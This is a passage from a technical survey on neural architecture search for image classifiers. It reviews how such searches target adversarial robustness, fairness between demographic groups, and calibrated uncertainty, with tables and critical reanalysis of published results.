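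The case for penalising curvature comes from work on training. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that adversarial training greatly reduces curvature, and that penalising curvature directly made networks about as robust as adversarial training did. But low curvature alone does not protect a network, because a loss that rises steeply in a straight line has no curvature and an attacker can still increase it. AdvRush also relies on the assumption that a design with low curvature under the supernet's weights will keep it after training from scratch.

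*AdvRush* (Mok et al., 2021) reports 55.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM after ordinary training and 50.0% under AutoAttack after adversarial training. The search is identical to DARTS until the penalty starts at epoch 50. This delay gives the supernet time to learn the task first.

### Balancing several goals

These penalties need a setting like γ to weight robustness. Another gradient-based method, E2RNAS, needs no such setting because it uses multiple-gradient descent to improve accuracy, robustness and resource use together. Each objective has its own gradient, g₁, g₂ and g₃. At every step, the algorithm picks non-negative weights c₁, c₂ and c₃ that add up to one and make ‖c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + c₃g₃‖ as small as possible, then moves against the resulting vector. With two gradients, (1, 0) for accuracy and (0, 2) for robustness, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined vector is (0.8, 0.4).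 A small step against this vector lowers both losses at the same rate.

The algorithm stops when no small step would improve all the objectives at once. The user therefore doesn't have to choose γ, but the trade-off the algorithm reaches depends on its starting point and path.

WsrNAS deals with a different choice, the strength of the attack. A design selected at ε = 8/255 might do badly at 16/255, so WsrNAS searches for robustness over a range of strengths, roughly

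minimise over α: sum over several ε of c_ε × (worst-case loss at ε)

where c_ε says how much each strength matters. Attacking every candidate at every strength would be slow, and according to Gambella and colleagues the method uses an estimator of the adversarial noise. They put the search at about 4 GPU-days, against half a day for RACL. The user still has to decide which strengths are realistic.

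### Every design in one space, adversarially trained

The papers on these methods all report success, but they use different search spaces, training recipes and attacks. *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, by Wu and colleagues, makes a fairer test possible with a benchmark called NAS-RobBench-201. They adversarially trained every distinct design in NAS-Bench-201 three times on each of three datasets, using different random seeds, which took about 107,000 GPU-hours. They used seven PGD steps with ε = 8/255 in training, then tested the networks under FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack.

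Architecture clearly affects robustness in this search space. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under FGSM ranges from about 40% to 70% across designs when perturbations are limited to 3/255. Under PGD with the larger limit of 8/255, the most robust design reaches 48.2% accuracy.

Wu and colleagues also used the benchmark to test whether ordinary training ranks the designs in the same order as adversarial training. They compared PGD accuracy after adversarial training with three measures that Jung and colleagues had recorded after ordinary training, using Spearman's coefficient. It runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's τ, but is the ordinary correlation between two lists of ranks. The coefficient was 0.970 for clean accuracy, 0.937 for FGSM accuracy and only 0.382 for PGD accuracy.

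Clean accuracy after ordinary training is the best predictor of which designs will resist PGD after adversarial training. PGD accuracy is less useful at that stage because nearly all ordinarily trained networks fail under the attack, so their ranking is largely noise. Clean accuracy still separates designs that learn well from designs that don't, and a design that learns well will probably also do better on the harder task of learning from attacked images.

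A high correlation doesn't guarantee a good choice among the top designs, though. The table shows how several searches did on CIFAR-10. The random and local searches could each look up 150 adversarially trained designs, and their figures are averages over 100 runs.

| Search | Clean accuracy | PGD, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Random search for clean accuracy | 77.9% | 47.0% |
| Local search for clean accuracy | 79.6% | 47.8% |
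| Local search for PGD accuracy | 79.4% | 48.1% |
| Most robust design in the space | 79.4% | 48.2% |
| AdvRush | 58.7% | 33.0% |
| DARTS | 33.2% | 21.3% |

Searching for PGD accuracy instead of clean accuracy gains 0.3 points, and even random search gets within 1.2 points of the best design. So a robustness objective is hardly worth using in this search space once every candidate is adversarially trained.

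AdvRush does much worse than random search. Its low clean accuracy suggests that it picked a generally poor design, as DARTS did. DARTS is known to collapse into skip connections on NAS-Bench-201. AdvRush beats DARTS by almost 12 points, so its penalty may help, but the penalty cannot make up for an unstable search. AdvRush may well do better in the larger space for which Mok and colleagues developed it.

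The benchmark supports Guo and colleagues' finding about dense connections, although a design can lose a couple of edges with little loss of robustness. The most robust design without any "zeroize" edges scores 48.3% under PGD, compared with 47.1% for the best design with two such edges and 31.9% for the best with four. The ten most robust designs have 3×3 convolutions on most edges, which again makes it hard to separate the effect of connections from that of size. The best design with four "zeroize" edges is the only one with lower accuracy under Square than under PGD at ε = 3/255 (44.3% against 45.3%), a mild sign of misleading gradients.

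Rankings also agreed well across the three datasets, unlike the rankings under strong attacks after ordinary training. Designs that resisted PGD also handled severe common corruptions well, with correlation coefficients above 0.9 for 14 of the 15 types. The exception is reduced contrast, at about −0.56. Wu and colleagues go too far in concluding that a search on this benchmark also guards against distribution shift, since common corruptions are artificial and the correlation for one of them is negative.

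### What the theory adds

Wu and colleagues also derive a limit on the error of an adversarially trained network. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a table K̃ with an entry for every pair of training images. The entry measures how similarly a small change in the weights would affect the network's output on both images, at the start of training and for an extremely wide network. For a two-class problem with labels y of +1 or −1, the robust error is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

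√(L² yᵀK̃⁻¹y / N) + √(log(1/p) / N)

with probability 1 − p, where L is the number of layers and N the number of training images. For robust error, the images in K̃ are attacked ones, some of them attacked twice in a row.

A search can use this limit because the architecture determines K̃, which can be estimated without training the network. A common shortcut uses only the smallest eigenvalue of K̃, λ_min. Since yᵀK̃⁻¹y is at most N/λ_min, the first term is at most L/√λ_min. But an error rate cannot exceed 1, so this simplified limit is informative only if λ_min is larger than about L², and more training images do not directly improve it. The theory also assumes that training changes the weights very little, which is unrealistic for the networks people use. It gives a reason to try the kernel as a quick score for ranking designs, but not to rely on it to predict their accuracy.

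### Evolving robustness without adversarial training

Valentim and colleagues object that adversarial training hides what the architecture contributes. Their evolutionary search, NERO-Net, gives every candidate ordinary training and scores it by

F = (1 + β²) × C × A / (C + β² × A)

C is clean accuracy, and A is the share of correctly classified images that the network still gets right under FGSM. They set β = 4, which favours clean accuracy. For the best candidate, with C = 87.5% and A = 33.3%, ten more points of C would add almost three times as much to the score as ten more points of A. They chose FGSM because a stronger attack would have reduced A to about zero for every candidate, leaving no differences in robustness to select on.

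Early runs exposed a loophole. A network that gives the same answer for every image is hard to attack. It can also look very robust, because A counts only the images the network classified correctly. The search now penalises any candidate that puts more than 90% of images in one class.

Valentim and colleagues started the search from NSGA-Net, a network from an earlier search for accuracy, and later trained both networks ten times each. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, they found:

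| Training and test | NSGA-Net | NERO-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean | 95.6% | 93.5% |
| Ordinary, FGSM | 38.0% | 44.8% |
| Adversarial, clean | 84.9% | 84.1% |
| Adversarial, AutoAttack | 40.0% | 34.0% |

The figures under attack count all test images, including those that the network misclassified before the attack. (The 40.4% that Valentim and colleagues report for NERO-Net under AutoAttack leaves those out.)

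NERO-Net gained almost seven points under FGSM, the attack it was selected on. But without adversarial training, its accuracy fell to about 0.1% under PGD, and with adversarial training, it did six points worse than the network the search started from. It is also eight times as large as that network, with 26.7 million parameters. Valentim and colleagues suggest that a network of that size needs a different training recipe. They may be right, but they haven't tested this idea with adversarial training.

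NERO-Net did better than NSGA-Net in one comparison, which used attacks that limit the overall size of the change to an image (the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes) instead of the change to each pixel. After adversarial training, NERO-Net scored about eight points higher against these attacks, although neither the search nor the training had used them.

### Hand-designed rivals

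People have also looked for robust designs by hand. According to Valentim and colleagues, earlier work on WideResNets found that making the last stage narrower and shallower can improve robustness. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) varied many more parts of residual networks (networks with skip connections) and used the results to design a family called RobustResNets. The smallest, A1, was 1.5 points more accurate than AdvRush under AutoAttack. It has 19.2 million parameters, 1.7 times fewer than the AdvRush network, which therefore has about 33 million.

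That means the comparison used an enlarged version of AdvRush. This is a normal way to compare cells. *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (2024), for instance, matches AdvRush and RACL for size by changing the number of cells and channels. But a search that tested small networks won't necessarily find the cell that scales up best, whereas the RobustResNets were designed for a range of sizes.

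Searching and designing by hand are also less different here than they sound. The rules behind the RobustResNets came from training many variants and keeping what worked, which is a search in which people choose the next step. Peng and colleagues took a similar approach in *Robust Principles* (2023), which sets out design rules for robust convolutional networks. Automated searches seem to have found networks that withstand attack better than ordinary hand-designed ones such as ResNet-18, but not better than those people designed for robustness.

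Extra training data can matter more than network size. The largest RobustResNet, A4, reached 61.1% accuracy under AutoAttack without extra images, while the much smaller A1 reached 63.7% with them.

### The price in clean accuracy

Adversarial training makes networks less accurate on ordinary images, but papers on robustness seldom report by how much. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures this loss for all 186 robust models on RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. It compares each model's clean accuracy with the published accuracy of the same architecture after ordinary training, or of a similar architecture where no such figure existed. The second CIFAR-10 row uses the limit on the overall size of the change.

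| Test | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap in clean accuracy (points) | Gap, exact matches only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, overall limit 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Only 90 of the models have an exact match, and only ten do on CIFAR-100, so the CIFAR-100 figure is rough. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models had extra training data, which probably raised their clean accuracy. If so, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by more than the table shows.

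Whether adversarial training is worth the lost accuracy on ordinary images depends on how often attacks happen. If an ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong and all errors are equally bad, the averages in the first row imply that the robust network makes fewer errors overall only when more than about one image in eight is an attack. Few systems face that many attacks, so the case for adversarial training usually depends on errors under attack being much more harmful than ordinary ones.

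A better architecture does little to reduce the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training, but it can provide more robustness for a similar loss. Five of the searched networks that Dong and colleagues tested, including RACL and DARTS, had about 97.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training. Adversarial training lowered each network's clean accuracy by between 13.4 and 14.0 points, while their accuracy under PGD ranged from 39.5% to 49.3%.

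## Can a search reduce bias between groups of people?

A network with high average accuracy may still recognise men more reliably than women. People usually try to correct this by rebalancing the training data, adding a penalty to the training loss or adjusting the network's answers afterwards, all of which leave the architecture unchanged. An architecture search could instead treat the gap between groups as a second objective and look for designs with high accuracy and a small gap.

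In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) tried to use a search to reduce bias in face identification, in which a system compares a photograph of someone with photographs of many people. A network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called features, and the system picks the photograph whose features are closest to those of the original.

### Measuring the gap

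The error is the share of photographs whose closest match shows a different person. The rank of a photograph is the number of photographs of other people that come closer than the right person does, so a correct match has rank 0. Then

rank disparity = |average rank for men − average rank for women|

Suppose four photographs of men have ranks 0, 0, 0 and 4, and four of women have ranks 0, 0, 0 and 12. The averages are 1 and 3, so the rank disparity is 2, even though both groups have an error of 25%. Rank disparity therefore depends heavily on how bad the worst mistakes are. It also tends to grow with the number of photographs, so values from different datasets are not comparable.

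Dooley and colleagues trained 29 existing architectures, from ResNets to vision transformers, on gender-balanced subsets of two datasets. CelebA has over 200,000 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, and VGGFace2 has 3.1 million photographs of 9,131 people. The gender labels record how others perceived the people in the photographs. The team trained each architecture with 9 to 13 combinations of optimiser, learning rate and head (the last layer and its loss function), for a total of 355 training runs.

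Among runs with an error below 30%, the correlation between error and rank disparity was only 0.113 on CelebA and 0.291 on VGGFace2, so choosing an accurate network does not guarantee a fair one. The most accurate networks, which are the ones people would want to use, also had low disparity on VGGFace2 but not on CelebA.

These runs don't show how much of the variation comes from architecture, because chance and the choice of head also matter. The best trade-offs for Xception65 used the ArcFace head, while those for Inception-ResNet used MagFace or CosFace. Ganesh, Strobel and colleagues (2023) found in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* that fairness measures vary widely between training runs, mainly because of the order in which the network sees the data. Changing the order for a single epoch shifted accuracy between groups, with almost no effect on overall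 accuracy. The instability was worst for under-represented groups, so training on gender-balanced data may reduce it. But when Dooley and colleagues retrained their best networks with three seeds, some networks' results still varied a lot.

### Turning two objectives into one score

The most accurate architecture on both datasets was the Dual Path Network (DPN), which repeats a block of three convolutions. Dooley and colleagues let the search choose a 1×1, 3×3 or 5×5 filter for each convolution, and whether to standardise the features before the filter, after it or not at all. These nine options per convolution give 9³ = 729 possible blocks. The search also chose one of three heads, one of three optimisers and the learning rate.

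The search combined SMAC, a Bayesian optimisation tool, with Hyperband, which saves time by stopping weak candidates early. In its simplest form, Hyperband would train a batch of candidates for 25 epochs, continue the better half to 50, and continue the better half of those to 100. This assumes that a candidate's fairness after 25 epochs predicts its fairness after 100.

Bayesian optimisation needs a single score for each candidate, and ParEGO, a method that Joshua Knowles published in 2006, provides one. It rescales error e and disparity d to run from 0 to 1, then computes

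score = max(λe, (1 − λ)d) + ρ(λe + (1 − λ)d)

where lower is better. The weight λ says how much error matters relative to disparity, and ParEGO draws a new λ at random in each round, so that the search explores different trade-offs. Dooley and colleagues set ρ to 0.05.

A plain weighted average would be simpler, but it can miss good compromises. For example, three networks with (e, d) equal to (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) are all Pareto-optimal. The third has a weighted average of 0.6 whatever the value of λ, while one of the other two always has an average of 0.5 or less, so a search using averages would never choose the compromise. With λ = 0.5, ParEGO gives the first two a score of 0.525 and the compromise 0.33. When two candidates have the same maximum, the small second term favours the one that does better on the other objective.

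### Were the searched networks fairer?

The search found one new design on VGGFace2 and three on CelebA. Dooley and colleagues compared them with existing networks, alone and combined with three standard remedies. Label flipping randomly changes some training labels in the group with higher accuracy. The angular method trains the network to separate people in the disadvantaged group more widely. SensitiveNets adds a network that removes information about the group from the features. Each cell shows error, then rank disparity:

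| Dataset and network | No remedy | SensitiveNets | Angular | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2, SMAC_301 | 3.66%, 0.23 | 6.20%, 0.41 | 4.14%, 0.25 | 4.95%, 0.18 |
| VGGFace2, DPN | 3.56%, 0.27 | 4.76%, 0.34 | 6.06%, 0.36 | 5.87%, 0.32 |
| VGGFace2, ReXNet | 4.09%, 0.27 | 4.75%, 0.25 | 5.47%, 0.26 | 5.73%, 0.45 |
| VGGFace2, Swin | 5.47%, 0.38 | 5.03%, 0.30 | 5.23%, 0.25 | 5.75%, 0.44 |
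| CelebA, SMAC_000 | 3.25%, 2.18 | 3.45%, 2.18 | 3.45%, 2.28 | 5.20%, 0.03 |
| CelebA, SMAC_010 | 4.14%, 2.27 | 3.99%, 2.12 | 4.50%, 2.50 | 12.27%, 5.46 |
| CelebA, SMAC_680 | 3.22%, 1.96 | 3.29%, 2.09 | 3.80%, 4.16 | 12.42%, 4.50 |
| CelebA, ArcFace | 11.30%, 4.60 | 9.10%, 3.00 | 9.90%, 5.60 | 13.56%, 2.70 |

On VGGFace2, SMAC_301 beats all nine combinations of an existing network and a remedy on both measures. It doesn't beat the plain DPN on both, because the DPN has a slightly lower error. However, Dooley and colleagues elsewhere give that DPN's error as 3.98%, and with that figure SMAC_301 would beat it on both measures.

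The size of the gain on CelebA is also unclear, because the paper's table and text disagree. In the table, the best searched network has an error 8 points below ArcFace's. In the text, the errors are 3.10% for the best searched network and 4.35% for ArcFace, a difference of 1.25 points.

A network can have a low rank disparity and still have a large gap in error. The published error, accuracy gap and error ratio for SMAC_301 imply that it misidentifies about 5.2% of photographs of women and 2.2% of those of men. The same calculation for the DPN, using its 3.98% error, gives about 5.9% and 2.1%. So the search seems to have lowered the error rate for women a little, but the resulting network still misidentifies women more than twice as often as men.

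Label flipping had inconsistent effects. It cut SMAC_000's disparity from 2.18 to 0.03, the lowest value on CelebA, but raised SMAC_010's disparity from 2.27 to 5.46 and its error from 4.14% to 12.27%.

 

The absolute value in the definition of rank disparity may explain the erratic results. Flipping labels makes the favoured group harder to recognise, so a certain amount of flipping removes the difference between groups, and more reverses it. SMAC_000 may just happen to be near the point where the difference is zero.

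### What the search changed

Dooley and colleagues conclude that biases are inherent in architectures. But their search tuned the training settings along with the block, while the existing architectures were trained with at most 13 preset combinations of settings. Two of the three searched configurations whose settings they list use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a standard optimiser, with learning rates of 0.28 and 0.32. The common preset for SGD was 0.1.

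Their transfer tests show how much training settings can matter. They tested networks trained on VGGFace2 on six other face datasets. On one of these, LFW, SMAC_301 reached 96.6% accuracy, while a DPN reached 93.0% when trained with the optimiser SGD and 78.7% when trained with AdamW. The 14.3-point gap between the two DPNs is about four times SMAC_301's lead over the better one. Running the same search over training settings with the original DPN block would show how much the new blocks add.

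The blocks themselves offer few clues. Dooley and colleagues report that the search preferred 3×3 convolutions followed by standardisation, but none of the four designs contains that operation, according to their own numbering of the operations. The block in SMAC_000 uses only 1×1 convolutions.

The searched networks also did fairly well on groups that the search did not account for. On a dataset labelled by race, they were Pareto-optimal in all ten comparisons (five fairness measures for each of two training datasets) and dominated the existing networks in five. On AgeDB, SMAC_301 was more accurate than the DPN trained with SGD (80.0% compared with 71.9%) and had a smaller gap between the best and worst age groups, though the gap was still very large (18.8 points compared with 22.5).

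To find out why SMAC_301 was fairer, Dooley and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict gender from the features in the network's last two layers. It was right 68% to 70% of the time, compared with 86% to 95% for three DPNs. Gender is therefore harder to predict from SMAC_301's features, which may contribute to its fairness. But hiding gender doesn't guarantee equal errors, as SMAC_301's results for women show, and the test covers only one searched network.

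### Income, credit and criminal records

Many decisions about people use tables of personal data instead of photographs. In *Fairer and More Accurate Tabular Models Through NAS*, Das and Dooley (2023) applied a similar search to two income datasets and to COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. They varied the number and width of layers in three kinds of network, along with training settings such as the learning rate.

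One of their fairness measures is the statistical parity difference. If a network predicts a high income for 30% of men and 18% of women, the difference is 0.12. In random samples of 100 configurations, this measure, averaged over six seeds, had a standard deviation above 0.05, and some choices shifted it by up to 0.40. Averaging over seeds makes chance a less likely explanation for this variation, but the configurations differed in training settings as well as architecture, so architecture alone may not explain it.

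A network that gives everyone the same answer has a parity difference of zero. Many of the simplest networks did this, so Das and Dooley dropped them from the main experiments. They also used balanced accuracy as the second objective. It averages the accuracies on positive and negative cases, so a constant answer scores only 50%.

Searching for accuracy alone sometimes found slightly more accurate networks, but they were much less fair. Searching for both accuracy and fairness found fairer networks with little or no loss of accuracy. The searched networks also outperformed a dozen existing methods for reducing bias, but many of those methods ran with default settings, so the comparison partly reflects the benefit of tuning.

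*Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML* (Simões and Correia, 2026) found a clearer trade-off between fairness and predictive performance. The search covered whole pipelines, from selecting the data to tuning the model, and its objective gave 80% of the weight to predictive performance and 20% to three fairness measures. Compared with a search for performance alone, it improved fairness by 14.5% on average and reduced predictive performance by 9.4%. The selected pipelines also used 35.7% less data, so the result is only weak evidence about architecture.

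Simões and Correia measured fairness across combinations of attributes such as age, race and sex, taking the difference between the highest and lowest values. This can reveal problems that are missed when each attribute is examined separately. But one of their datasets has a category with about 0.1% of its 48,842 people, or roughly 50, and combinations that include it are smaller still. With so few people, the highest and lowest values may depend heavily on chance.

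### Skin images and small devices

A phone or a cheap medical device needs a small network, which may not be a fair one. In *The Larger The Fairer?*, whose method is called FaHaNa, Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2022) searched for small, fair networks that recognise five skin diseases. They defined unfairness as

U = sum over groups of |accuracy for the group − overall accuracy|

and gave each candidate the reward

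R = accuracy − U

if it was fast and accurate enough, and −1 otherwise. The accuracy requirement excludes networks such as SqueezeNet, which had a lower U than most of the small networks they tested but only 15.65% accuracy.

Before searching, Sheng and colleagues compared how a trained MobileNetV2 responded to light and dark skin at each layer. The early layers responded similarly to both, so the team froze them and searched only the later ones. This reduced the search space from 10¹⁹ designs to 10⁹ and made the search up to 2.67 times as fast.

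| Network | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy, light skin | Accuracy, dark skin | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MnasNet 0.5 | 0.94 | 78.54% | 33.33% | 0.452 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.23 | 81.27% | 58.02% | 0.233 |
| FaHaNa-Small | 0.42 | 81.46% | 61.73% | 0.197 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 83.98% | 65.43% | 0.186 |
| FaHaNa-Fair | 5.5 | 84.22% | 66.67% | 0.176 |

The search found networks that are substantially smaller but only very slightly fairer. All the accuracies for dark skin are multiples of 1/81, which suggests that the test set had 81 images of dark skin. If so, FaHaNa-Small classified 50 correctly and MobileNetV2 47, while FaHaNa-Fair beat ResNet-50 by one image. The images of light and dark skin also came from different collections, so some of the gap in accuracy between the two groups may reflect differences in photography or diagnosis.

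Extra data reduced bias more than the search did. When Sheng and colleagues trained with five times as much dark-skin data, MobileNetV2's U fell from 0.233 to 0.153, well below what FaHaNa-Small had achieved without the extra data. Across six small networks, the range of U fell from 0.197–0.452 to 0.137–0.192. FaHaNa-Small was still the fairest, but architecture mattered much less. *Data-Algorithm-Architecture Co-Optimization for Fair Neural Networks on Skin Lesion Dataset* (2024) describes a later search that chooses both the architecture and the mix of groups in each training batch.

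*MoENAS* (Mecharbat, Marchisio and colleagues, 2025) searched for small networks that detect whether a photograph contains a person. The networks have nine layers with one to eight "experts" each, and a router sends each part of the image to one expert. The search trained 127 designs and used them to predict the accuracy, fairness and robustness of others. Images of people with similar skin tones tended to go to the same experts.

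Mecharbat and colleagues report that their search reduced the accuracy gap between the lightest and darkest of ten skin tones to 5.6 points, from an average of 14.1 for existing networks. Their results table implies a smaller improvement, from an average of 9.7 points to 5.0. Either way, the gap roughly halved. However, they appear to have used the same test dataset to choose designs and to report results, which would make the chosen design look better than it is.

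Sheng and colleagues found larger networks fairer, Mecharbat and colleagues found them less fair, and Dooley and colleagues found no significant correlation between size and fairness, so a designer can't rely on size as a guide to fairness.

### Does the bias come from the architecture or the data?

Two observations suggest that architectures have biases of their own. Dooley and colleagues trained on equal numbers of men and women and still found gaps between groups. They also cite Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022), *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, for the finding that untrained networks have biases similar to those of trained ones.

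Neither observation rules out the data as a source of the bias. Equal numbers of photographs don't ensure equal variety or quality. An untrained network has learned nothing from training data, but its results still depend on the test photographs. If the men in a test set differ more from one another in hair or lighting than the women do, almost any network will tell the men apart more easily.

The test data can reverse the direction of a bias. In *Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems*, Jaiswal, Basu and colleagues (2025) tested gender prediction with 266 combinations of model, loss function and dataset. A small convolutional network was always less accurate for men on photographs of Hollywood celebrities and for women on photographs of cricketers, although both datasets were gender-balanced. An architecture search that closed the accuracy gap between men and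 women on one dataset could therefore widen it on the other.

Architecture still made a difference, as adding skip connections to the small network tended to raise accuracy for women and lower it for men. Jaiswal and colleagues also found smaller gaps in larger models, but those had extensive pretraining, while the small one learned from scratch on about 17,000 images.

Pretraining causes the same difficulty in *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), which concerns attempts to fool face recognition, for example with a printed photograph. A pretrained vision transformer was fairer and more accurate than older methods, while a smaller transformer trained from scratch had an error rate 3.3 times as high for one ethnic group as for another. The paper attributes the pretrained model's fairness to architecture and pretraining together. In *Faces of Fairness* (2025), which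 compares models that recognise facial expressions, a vision transformer was the most biased, so an architecture that is fair on one task may not be fair on another.

### Designs that discourage shortcuts

A network may treat groups unequally because it relies on a shortcut, a feature that usually goes with the right answer in the training data but not for everyone. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2022), in *OccamNets*, designed a network by hand to rely less on shortcuts. It can make its prediction at an early layer if the image is easy, and its training favors using only a small part of the image.

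One test of OccamNet used Biased MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with six misleading features, including colour, size and background texture. Each feature matches the digit 95% of the time in training but is uninformative in the test. An ordinary ResNet-18 scored 36.8% and the OccamNet version 65.0%. On digits with an unusual colour, accuracy rose from 32.1% to 61.5%. The best of four existing remedies reached 48.6% on ResNet-18, even though it had labels for the misleading features.

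The gains were smaller on more realistic images, from 35.6% to 43.4% for objects on misleading backgrounds and from 51.3% to 52.6% for photographs of human actions. For the first two datasets, Shrestha and colleagues also tuned their settings on validation images without the misleading correlations, and people often lack such images in practice.

The method's benefit comes from combining a change to the architecture, the early exits, with a change to training, the loss term that limits the area used. Accuracy on Biased MNIST fell to 35.9% with a single exit at the end, and to 48.2% without the loss term. None of the fairness searches described here could have found this design, because none included early exits among its options.

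## Can a search produce networks that know when they may be wrong?

Every network makes mistakes, and a mistake does less harm if the network's confidence was low. A clinic could, for instance, send a scan to a specialist whenever the network's confidence is below 90%. But if the network gives its wrong answers 99% confidence, the specialist won't see those scans, even if the network's average accuracy is high.

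Good calibration helps less with images that belong to none of the classes a network was trained on, because no label it can choose is correct. A network trained only on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 should flag a photograph of a house number instead of labeling it. A well-calibrated network can fail to do this, because researchers usually measure calibration on images that belong to the training classes.

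### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts a network's answers into bins by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a network classifies 100 images. On 60 of them its average confidence is 90%, but it gets only 48 right, or 80%. On the other 40 its average confidence is 60%, and it gets 26 right, or 65%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%.

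A network that gives every CIFAR-10 class a probability of 0.1 on every image has an ECE of zero but is useless, so researchers also report the negative log-likelihood, which is −ln(probability given to the right label) averaged over images. The loss for an image is 0.11 if the right label gets a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 if it gets 0.01, so confident errors raise the average sharply.

### An ensemble of different designs

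People can build uncertainty estimates into almost any network, for example by adding an output that predicts how far off the answer may be. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that such changes usually affect how well the network does its main task. A deep ensemble doesn't need them. It averages the probabilities from several copies of one architecture, each trained from a different random start, so confidence falls where the copies disagree.

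Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*, replaced the copies with different architectures. For an ensemble of M networks, Neural Ensemble Search (NES) tries to solve

minimise over α₁, …, α_M: L_val(average of the M networks' outputs)

where each network has its own architecture and trains separately. Even with three members and the 15,625 designs of NAS-Bench-201, there are almost four trillion combinations, so NES splits the problem into two steps.

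NES first builds a pool of trained networks, 400 for the CIFAR datasets. One version draws the designs at random. The other uses an evolutionary search with a population of 50 and picks each parent at random from ten members that work well together. Networks that drop out of the population stay in the pool.

The second step builds the ensemble greedily. It starts with the network that has the lowest validation loss, then repeatedly adds whichever network gives the ensemble the lowest validation loss, until there are M members. A near-copy of an existing member helps little, even if it is very accurate, so this step may choose a weaker network that is right where the others are wrong.

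A small example shows why disagreement helps. If two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the correct label, their losses are 0.11 and 1.20, which average 0.65. The ensemble averages their probabilities to 0.6, for a loss of 0.51. Zaidi and colleagues prove that an ensemble's loss on an image always lies between the lowest loss and the average loss of its members.

To prepare for a shift, NES selects the ensemble members on corrupted validation images. Because data from the future distribution are unavailable, Zaidi and colleagues used four corruptions for selection and the 15 common corruptions for testing. The two sets are fairly similar, since the speckle noise and Gaussian blur used for selection resemble several of the test corruptions. They also selected a separate ensemble for each severity level and tested it at that level, which a user could do only if they knew in advance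 how severe the shift would be.

### Results at equal ensemble size

The table compares the evolutionary version of NES with two deep ensembles of the same size. The first uses a design chosen for ordinary images, which is the published DARTS design in the DARTS space and the design with the best validation loss in NAS-Bench-201. The second uses a design from a random search, chosen on corrupted validation images when the test images are corrupted. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Each cell shows the classification error on ordinary images, followed by the error on images with the highest level of corruption.

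| Dataset and search space | Members | Deep ensemble, design for ordinary images | Deep ensemble, random search | NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DARTS | 10 | 10.0%, 42.9% | 10.8%, 41.1% | 9.4%, 37.4% |
| CIFAR-100, DARTS | 10 | 30.9%, 68.5% | 33.2%, 64.3% | 30.4%, 61.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, DARTS | 10 | 39.1%, 71.6% | 37.5%, 70.5% | 37.0%, 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10, NAS-Bench-201 | 3 | 7.2%, 46.3% | 7.8%, 37.1% | 7.6%, 33.0% |
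| CIFAR-100, NAS-Bench-201 | 3 | 26.4%, 69.9% | 26.3%, 64.5% | 23.5%, 60.0% |

On ordinary images, NES usually beats the better deep ensemble by about half a point, though in one case it does worse. Under heavy corruption, its advantage is much larger on the CIFAR datasets but nearly disappears on Tiny ImageNet.

Part of the gain under corruption comes from using corrupted images to select designs. For CIFAR-10 in NAS-Bench-201, selecting a single design this way lowers the error by 9.2 points, and mixing designs lowers it by another 4.1. In the DARTS space, selection lowers the error by 1.8 points, and mixing designs lowers it by another 3.7.

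NES also has more networks to choose from than a deep ensemble, which keeps every copy it trains. To test whether this explained NES's advantage, Zaidi and colleagues trained many copies of one design on Tiny ImageNet and selected among them greedily. With 400 trained networks for each method, NES still had the lower loss, and its evolutionary version did so even with 200.

An NES ensemble can outperform a deep ensemble even when its members are weaker on average. On CIFAR-10 in the DARTS space, the NES members had an average loss of 0.493, against 0.438 for the members of the random-search deep ensemble. But picking the best member for each image gave an average loss of 0.088 for NES and 0.125 for the deep ensemble, so the NES members' strengths were more complementary. On Tiny ImageNet, the NES members were both slightly stronger on average and more varied.

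Calibration also improved on CIFAR-10, where the expected calibration error (ECE) was up to 40% lower than that of the baselines. On Fashion-MNIST, an easy set of clothing pictures, all the methods had about the same ECE.

Variety can also come from training settings. In a separate comparison, Zaidi and colleagues kept the DARTS design and varied the learning rate and the strength of regularisation. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, this ensemble had an error of 28.1%, against 28.4% for NES. At the highest level of corruption, its error was 67.2%, against 60.7% for NES. Varying the architecture therefore seems to help mainly under shift, at least when the networks are selected using similar shifts.

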